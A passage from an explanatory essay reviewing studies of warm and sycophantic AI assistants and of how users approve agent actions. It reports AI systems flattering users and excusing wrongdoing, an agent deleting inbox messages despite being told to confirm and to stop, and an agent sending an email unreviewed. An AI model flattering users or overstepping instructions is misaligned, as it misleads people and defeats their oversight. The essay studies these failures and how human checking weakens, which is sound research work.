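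*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with three small models: Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The last two are newer than any model in the Oxford experiment. The team trained the models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with warm versions. On the trivia, misconception and medical tests, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss.

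Shi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that warmth "is not the root cause". Their results support that for their own models but don't explain the Oxford results. If retraining on these conversations were enough to cause the damage, the Oxford team's cold models should have become less accurate too. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and the harm from so much retraining could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. Their misconception and medical tests were also multiple-choice, which leaves a model less room to give a friendly but evasive answer than the Oxford team's open questions do.

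Repeating the Oxford experiment with the original replies would help settle the matter. Neither team retrained any of the large models that leading companies sell in late 2026, and a company with more elaborate training methods might avoid the problem. The exact cause matters less to users, though. If retraining makes an assistant friendlier but less accurate, they notice the friendliness but probably not the extra errors.

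### More errors, and more of them accepted

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, so the errors that matter are the ones users accept:

accepted errors = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted.

Suppose a neutral assistant is wrong 20% of the time and its users accept half of the wrong answers. Now suppose warmth training raises the error rate to 30%, and the friendly tone doubles the odds that a user accepts a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues estimated roughly that increase in odds in their quiz. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, so acceptance rises from 50% to 67%.

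| | Users accept 50% of wrong answers | Users accept 67% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of answers are wrong | 10% | 13% |
| 30% of answers are wrong | 15% | 20% |

Accepted errors double from 10% to 20% of all answers, although neither change alone would have doubled them. These figures are illustrative because they combine results from different studies. One tested models without users, and the other tested users with a chatbot whose error rate was fixed at 50%. The 10-point rise in errors is also somewhat larger than the Oxford average.

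To keep accepted errors at 10%, users of the warm assistant would have to accept only a third of its wrong answers. They would need to be more careful than users of the neutral assistant, but in this example the warm assistant's manner makes them less careful. Their experience with the neutral version would also mislead them, because the same amount of checking would no longer be enough.

The real total could be higher, because the two shares may not be independent. When a model errs by agreeing with something the user already believes, the user has little reason to doubt it. If all the extra errors were of this kind and users accepted 95% of them, accepted errors would reach 23%. But extra errors that are easy to spot, such as an invoice total with too many zeros, would lower the total.

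### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to a model that takes their side, which the Oxford experiment can't show. Their three experiments at Stanford University, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, involved 2,405 people and focused on quarrels, in which a flattering adviser can persuade someone that they have nothing to apologise for.

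They first tested 11 models, including GPT-5, without any extra training for warmth. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of agreement, measured on seven-point scales, in one of the experiments with imagined disputes and in the live one.

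| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

These are opinions and intentions, but participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a supportive reply. Nobody sent the messages, so the study did not observe real apologies.

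The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery, because the experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live chat in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from people giving way to a harsh critic. For the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel sure of themselves.

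Participants rated the agreeable chatbot as more trustworthy and expected to use it again. This matters for caution because flattery would do limited damage if people stopped using chatbots that failed to challenge them. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants also rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective.

### Can a model be warm without flattering?

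Warmth and flattery are different. A doctor can be kind while telling a patient that they are wrong, and an official can approve a foolish request without being warm. If the two can be separated, a developer could keep the friendly tone and remove the undue agreement.

One of the Stanford experiments, with 804 people, varied agreement and style independently. Each reply was either supportive or critical, and was written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. The experiment could have missed a style effect of a few tenths of a point, but it is very unlikely to have missed one close to the 2 points that agreement produced. Making a flattering assistant sound more formal would therefore probably do little to protect its users' judgement.

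A friendly tone may even make a chatbot's agreement less convincing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either kept its position or shifted towards the user's. Shifting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot but raised trust in the neutral one. Perhaps users see the shift as an attempt to please when it comes with compliments, and as a considered judgement when it doesn't.

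Flattery in sober language can be hard to recognise. Stanford University describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply contains no emojis or praise, but it still excuses the lie. One remedy the Stanford team found was to tell a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute", which made it more critical without any instruction about tone.

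A friendly tone is harder to separate from approval in training. The Oxford team asked for warm rewrites that included reassurance and "validating their feelings", so their models learned a kind of approval along with the friendly tone. A model trained on replies from people who are good at disagreeing kindly, such as skilled therapists, might turn out differently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

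There is some evidence that models can be both warm and accurate. When the Oxford team told Llama-70B to be warm, without retraining it, its accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.1% to 82.5%. The same instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points, and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%. The model did best on trivia when they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

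Shi and colleagues also retrained their three small models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, all with warm replies. Accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine fell by only 0.6 points on average. But the models may not have become much warmer. On a five-point scale, their empathy scores on counselling questions rose by 0.14 and 0.09 points for two models and fell by 0.39 for the third. Most of the other empathy measures, though, favoured the warm versions.

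The results were more worrying on a test of honesty, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. After the same warm training, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions trained to suit their tone to the task did better; two lost 8 and 6 points, and one gained 20. The test had only 125 questions, and in the team's larger experiment, models trained for warmth did no worse on it than models trained on the original replies. But if the result holds up, a warm assistant could pass accuracy tests and still tell an anxious user that a doubtful invoice is fine.

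## Approving what an assistant does: payments, messages and deletions

A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot still has to act on it before it causes harm, and may notice the mistake first. But when an agent proposes a payment, the user's approval is the last step. The user also has more to assess than with an answer. They have to follow a plan with several stages, work out what else each action will change, and decide within seconds, perhaps for the fortieth time that day. An action can also be wrong even if all the facts in it are correct. For example, sending a well-written email to the right professor is still a mistake if the student wanted to wait until Monday.

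An approval prompt protects the user only if the software can't go ahead without an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop.

### A week in Japan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people doing six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak language model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into one action, such as a search or a transfer. Some participants could edit the plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both, and the rest did neither.

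One task was to plan a trip to Japan from 1 to 7 October. It had to take in Tokyo Disneyland, Mount Fuji and several other sights, with the deer park at Nara on 4 October and hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. A user could catch an error at four points:

1. in the plan, if it leaves out Nara or the price limit
2. in the agent's search, if the dates or the destination are wrong
3. in the itinerary the agent picks, if it doesn't match the request
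4. in the choice of hotels, if they cost too much

A real booking would include a payment. Before approving it, the user should also check the refund terms and who will receive their passport details. Correcting a mistake after paying may cost money.

In the experiment the plan was correct, and the agent usually went wrong at the third point by choosing an itinerary that didn't fit. The trip came out right 6% of the time when nobody could intervene and 23% of the time when users approved each action. Approval helped, but about three-quarters of the people who could have stopped the wrong trip still ended up with one. They had to compare the itinerary with a request that contained 11 details, and an itinerary for Japan still looks appealing when it doesn't match the request.

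The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The last two columns show how often the task came out right.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | No user approval | User approved each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 94% | 44% | 42% |
| Set an alarm | Good | 95% | 95% | 89% |
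| Book flights | Good | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan the trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On average, people trusted the faulty plans as often as the good ones, 87% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the faulty plans misled people because they were clear and well organised and covered most of what the task required.

That is harsh on the participants who trusted the plan for the credit card bill. The plan had a flaw, but the payment usually went through correctly, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is a better test. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could do only one thing per step, so one transaction never happened. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but 84% still trusted the plan.

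Approving each action made almost no difference overall, with tasks coming out right 54% of the time without approval and 53% with it. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, and participants could earn only 5 pence for each correct result. Still, the results in the table give little reason to think that someone who clicks "proceed" at every step has checked each one.

### Wanting to be asked

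In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send email. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. When the agent compared three internship offers for them, trust averaged 3.95 and the wish to be asked averaged 2.50. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish to be asked averaged 4.65.

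All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told it to send the email but still thought something should have stopped it until a person had read the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user has no complaint about the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did more than they would have authorised.

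They suspect that people react this way to actions that are irreversible and visible to others, more than to high stakes as such. Their evidence is a task in which the agent identified the final version of an assignment. The stakes were high, but the wish to be asked averaged only 2.40. However, the agent only named the file and did not submit it, so the student could still check. The researchers accept that the tasks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The email was also rated least successful (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result.

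People who want to be asked before an assistant acts may not read the prompt carefully. Yan's experiment tested what people do. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second relied on a model that reviewed the actions automatically. A third set a standing rule in advance for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never".

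People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they often said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the user's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan's figures imply that this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. The automatic reviewer blocked about 54%, and people who decided on every action blocked about 60%.

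Fatigue can't be the main reason for that last difference. People who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average and the others saw 18, so fatigue should have made the second group more careless. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They may also not have minded some of the extra actions, since an action can be welcome even if nobody requested it, and approving one in a simulation has no real consequences.

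Students in one study messaged a chat assistant about as often for deletions as for lookups, although we might expect people who are wary of consequential actions to do their own deleting. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 students 16 tasks in a website's control panel, such as finding a post, editing a user's details or deleting either one. Fifty of the students could hand tasks to the assistant. They sent it 0.39 messages per deletion, 0.39 per lookup and 0.25 per update, but the differences were not significant (p = .086).

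Dizon and colleagues are right to call the result inconclusive, because a count of messages can't show how carefully someone wrote them or checked the outcome. The students also had instructions to delete those posts and users, so they didn't have to decide whether the deletion was wise. A clearer finding was that about half the variation in use of the assistant came from stable differences between people. Similarly, in the quiz with the warm chatbot, some people always checked and others never did.

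### How people ration their checking

Most users of agents don't try to check everything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI said in interviews that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, reports similar factors, along with fatigue.

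This roughly follows the rule for when a check is worthwhile. One interviewee checked the system's work until it seemed to be doing well, then stopped. A run of correct payments does justify a lower estimate of the error rate, but even if one payment in 50 is wrong, there is a 67% chance that 20 in a row will be correct.

The same researchers then watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills do six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

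In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests, so carelessness in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the misses. But in only 40 did they look at a risk connected with the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 they recognised what that evidence meant. Rerunning the supplied billing example would never have exposed the missing refunds, whereas testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, someone using a payment assistant might open the electrician's invoice and confirm that it says 500 pounds, but never look at the account number.

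People seldom felt that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, though part of the difference is presumably the time it takes to fix something.

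People may pay closer attention for a while after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, users who become more careful after an assistant's obvious mistake may relax again once a payment goes smoothly.

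### Too many prompts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents depend on users to supervise them but make that supervision hard. Users have to check the agent's actions while trying to get their own work done. To judge a single approval prompt properly, they would need to know the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done so far and what the next action could set off, and the agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it. Since nearly all the prompts are routine, people start approving them out of habit.

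In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think that agents similarly weaken, over time, the skills people need to supervise them. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could reinforce an agent's mistakes.

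The argument about overload seems stronger than the one about lost skills, at least for household tasks. Much of the evidence on skills comes from work such as writing and programming. People are unlikely to forget how to compare two account numbers, although they can lose the habit of doing it.

Published approval rates fit the overload argument. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

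Neither number by itself shows much about how careful users are. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves the other 99, so a 97% approval rate could come from users who judge each command well or from users who don't judge them at all. People may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, not because the plan seems dangerous.

In a more informative experiment, the company hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

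Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, and the study's design probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not harm anything of theirs. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who gets through 50 prompts, since people who click quickly will see more of them. Even so, people who refuse only one clearly dangerous command in seven provide little protection. Yan's participants did far better, blocking about 60% of unrequested actions, but they saw only 18 prompts and had no technical commands to decipher.

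Many people switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), named after the "you only live once" setting that approves everything, examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked information the user needed. For instance, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks harmless, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

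Users can reasonably stop reading prompts that show too little to reveal most errors. If reading the prompt for the electrician's payment catches only 5% of errors, a pound's worth of checking prevents an average loss of 50p instead of £8. More prompts of the same kind won't make reading them worthwhile, but a prompt that shows the new account number next to last month's might.

### Ways to keep users careful, and what they cost

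Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make people think about a problem before or while they get a machine's help, such as having them commit to their own answer before they see the advice. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the order matters because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own.

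Deciding first isn't enough on its own. People in the simulated drone strikes and the Leiden quiz gave their own answer before they got the machine's, and many still switched. Deciding first should work better if the user's answer comes from a reliable source. For example, a payment assistant could have the user type the last four digits of the account number from the invoice before it shows the number it is about to pay. The user would have to do this for correct payments too, which means 49 times for each error if 2% of payments are wrong.

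In the experiment by He and colleagues, letting people review and edit the plan fixed some faulty plans but damaged others that had been fine. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing raised the share of currency exchanges that came out right from zero to between 10% and 13%. But when people did not approve individual actions, the alarm task came out right 95% of the time if they could not edit the plan and 75% if they could. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

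Another option is to stop for confirmation partway through a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses the stopping points to minimise the total time a task takes. Suppose each of 30 steps has a 3% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, and a user who checks only at the end may have to redo nearly everything. With a stop every ten steps, the chance of an error between stops is about 26%, and an error means redoing at most ten steps.

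When 48 people supervised agents with and without intermediate stops, the stops cut the time by 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them. Safeguards rarely save effort, but this one did because people had less work to redo. That benefit doesn't apply to actions that can't be redone, such as a payment to the wrong account. The agent has to stop before such actions, even if stopping slows the whole task.

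Live supervision helps to some extent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch an agent use web pages with manipulative designs, such as settings that assume consent unless the user changes them. The agent avoided more of these traps under supervision, but supervising it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. Live supervision also takes away much of the reason for having an agent.

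Automatic review reduces the need for users to check actions themselves, rather than making them more careful. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Yan's automatic reviewer did much worse, probably in part because it is harder to tell whether a user wanted a particular email sent than whether a command is destructive.

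Pochampally and colleagues recommend previews and explicit confirmation for actions that are irreversible or that other people will see. They didn't test this, but it could save users time. If an agent takes 100 actions in a day and a proper check takes 20 seconds, checking everything takes 33 minutes. If only three of the actions can't be undone, checking those takes one minute. The prompts would also be rare enough to stand out.

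The difficulty is deciding which actions should require the extra step. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by what they can do. On 100 new tools, many of them deliberately hard cases, its main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time. An agent that labels a deletion as an "edit" would skip the extra step when the user needs it. Developers can avoid some of this problem by making actions reversible, for example by holding an email for ten minutes before sending it or keeping deleted files for a month. These measures reduce the loss from a mistake without requiring the user's attention.

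### Would people approve more from a friendly agent?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people a warm or neutral agent and then recorded what they approved, which permissions they granted or how much they let it spend. Nor does any seem to have done this with more and less human-like agents. The robo-adviser experiments came closest, but the program they tested only gave advice, and its chat version was both warmer and more conversational than the form.

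Recent experiments on an AI's manner mostly measure only how people feel about it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a model's warmth affected every impression measured, including trust and usefulness. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* varied a chatbot's warmth and empathy, along with other features, for 2,400 people in six countries, and measured engagement and trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs for a decision-support AI system, and human-like writing did most to make it seem human. The paper studies how risky people think a system is, which is more closely related to approval than trust is, but is still an impression.

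The findings on advice may extend to approvals, because approving an action means accepting the claims behind it. Someone who approves the electrician's payment accepts, among other things, that the invoice is genuine and the account number is correct. If a warm tone makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's false claims, it should also make them more willing to approve actions based on those claims. Users also approve actions quickly and rarely learn that they were wrong. If a tidy layout helped faulty plans win people's trust, a pleasant manner might do the same. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an argument that an agreeable tone and smooth interaction remove the friction people need to think for themselves.

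He and colleagues' data offer some indirect evidence that warmth could make users less careful. People more inclined to trust automation were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had done a task correctly (a correlation of −0.17). If warmth raises trust, it could have a similar effect, but this correlation compares different people and doesn't show what happens when a design makes the same person more trusting. One participant called the agent "very robotic, which makes it difficult to trust". This suggests that manner can matter when an agent acts, and that a cold manner may keep some users wary.

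There are also good reasons to doubt that a warm assistant makes people less careful about approving actions. People seem to treat actions differently from advice. The students wanted far more say over the email than over the internship comparison. Someone who is already wary of an action may pay less attention to how nicely the agent proposes it. Many approval prompts are also plain, software-generated boxes with none of the assistant's personality. And in the Georgia Tech experiments, people liked a human-like voice agent more but followed its moral advice less, so liking an agent does not necessarily lead to compliance.

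Even if users already approve most dangerous actions, a warm tone could remove much of the caution that remains. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If a warm tone doubled the odds of approval, as it roughly did for wrong answers in the quiz, approvals would rise to about 93% and refusals would fall from 14% to about 7%, removing about half of the protection that the prompts still gave. Yan's participants who decided on every action approved about 40% of the unrequested ones. Doubling those odds would raise approvals to about 57%.

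Warmth seems likely to have some effect when the assistant asks for approval itself, in the same chat and voice as everything else it says. When a plain confirmation box appears after many others, the number of boxes and what they show probably matter much more than the assistant's tone.

Yan's simulated day would be easy to adapt to test whether a warm tone affects approvals. Everyone would see the same 18 actions, with approval requests written in either a warm or a neutral tone, and the researchers would count approvals of requested and unrequested actions separately. Judging by the precision of Yan's results, an experiment of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points, which is what doubling the odds of approval would produce. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people.

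The experiment should also have the assistant ask for standing permission, because a user who grants it no longer approves each action. An assistant that has been friendly for months might ask whether it should pay the bills from now on. If the user agrees, and the assistant pays ten bills a month with 2% of payments wrong, it will make an average of 2.4 wrong payments a year without asking the user first.
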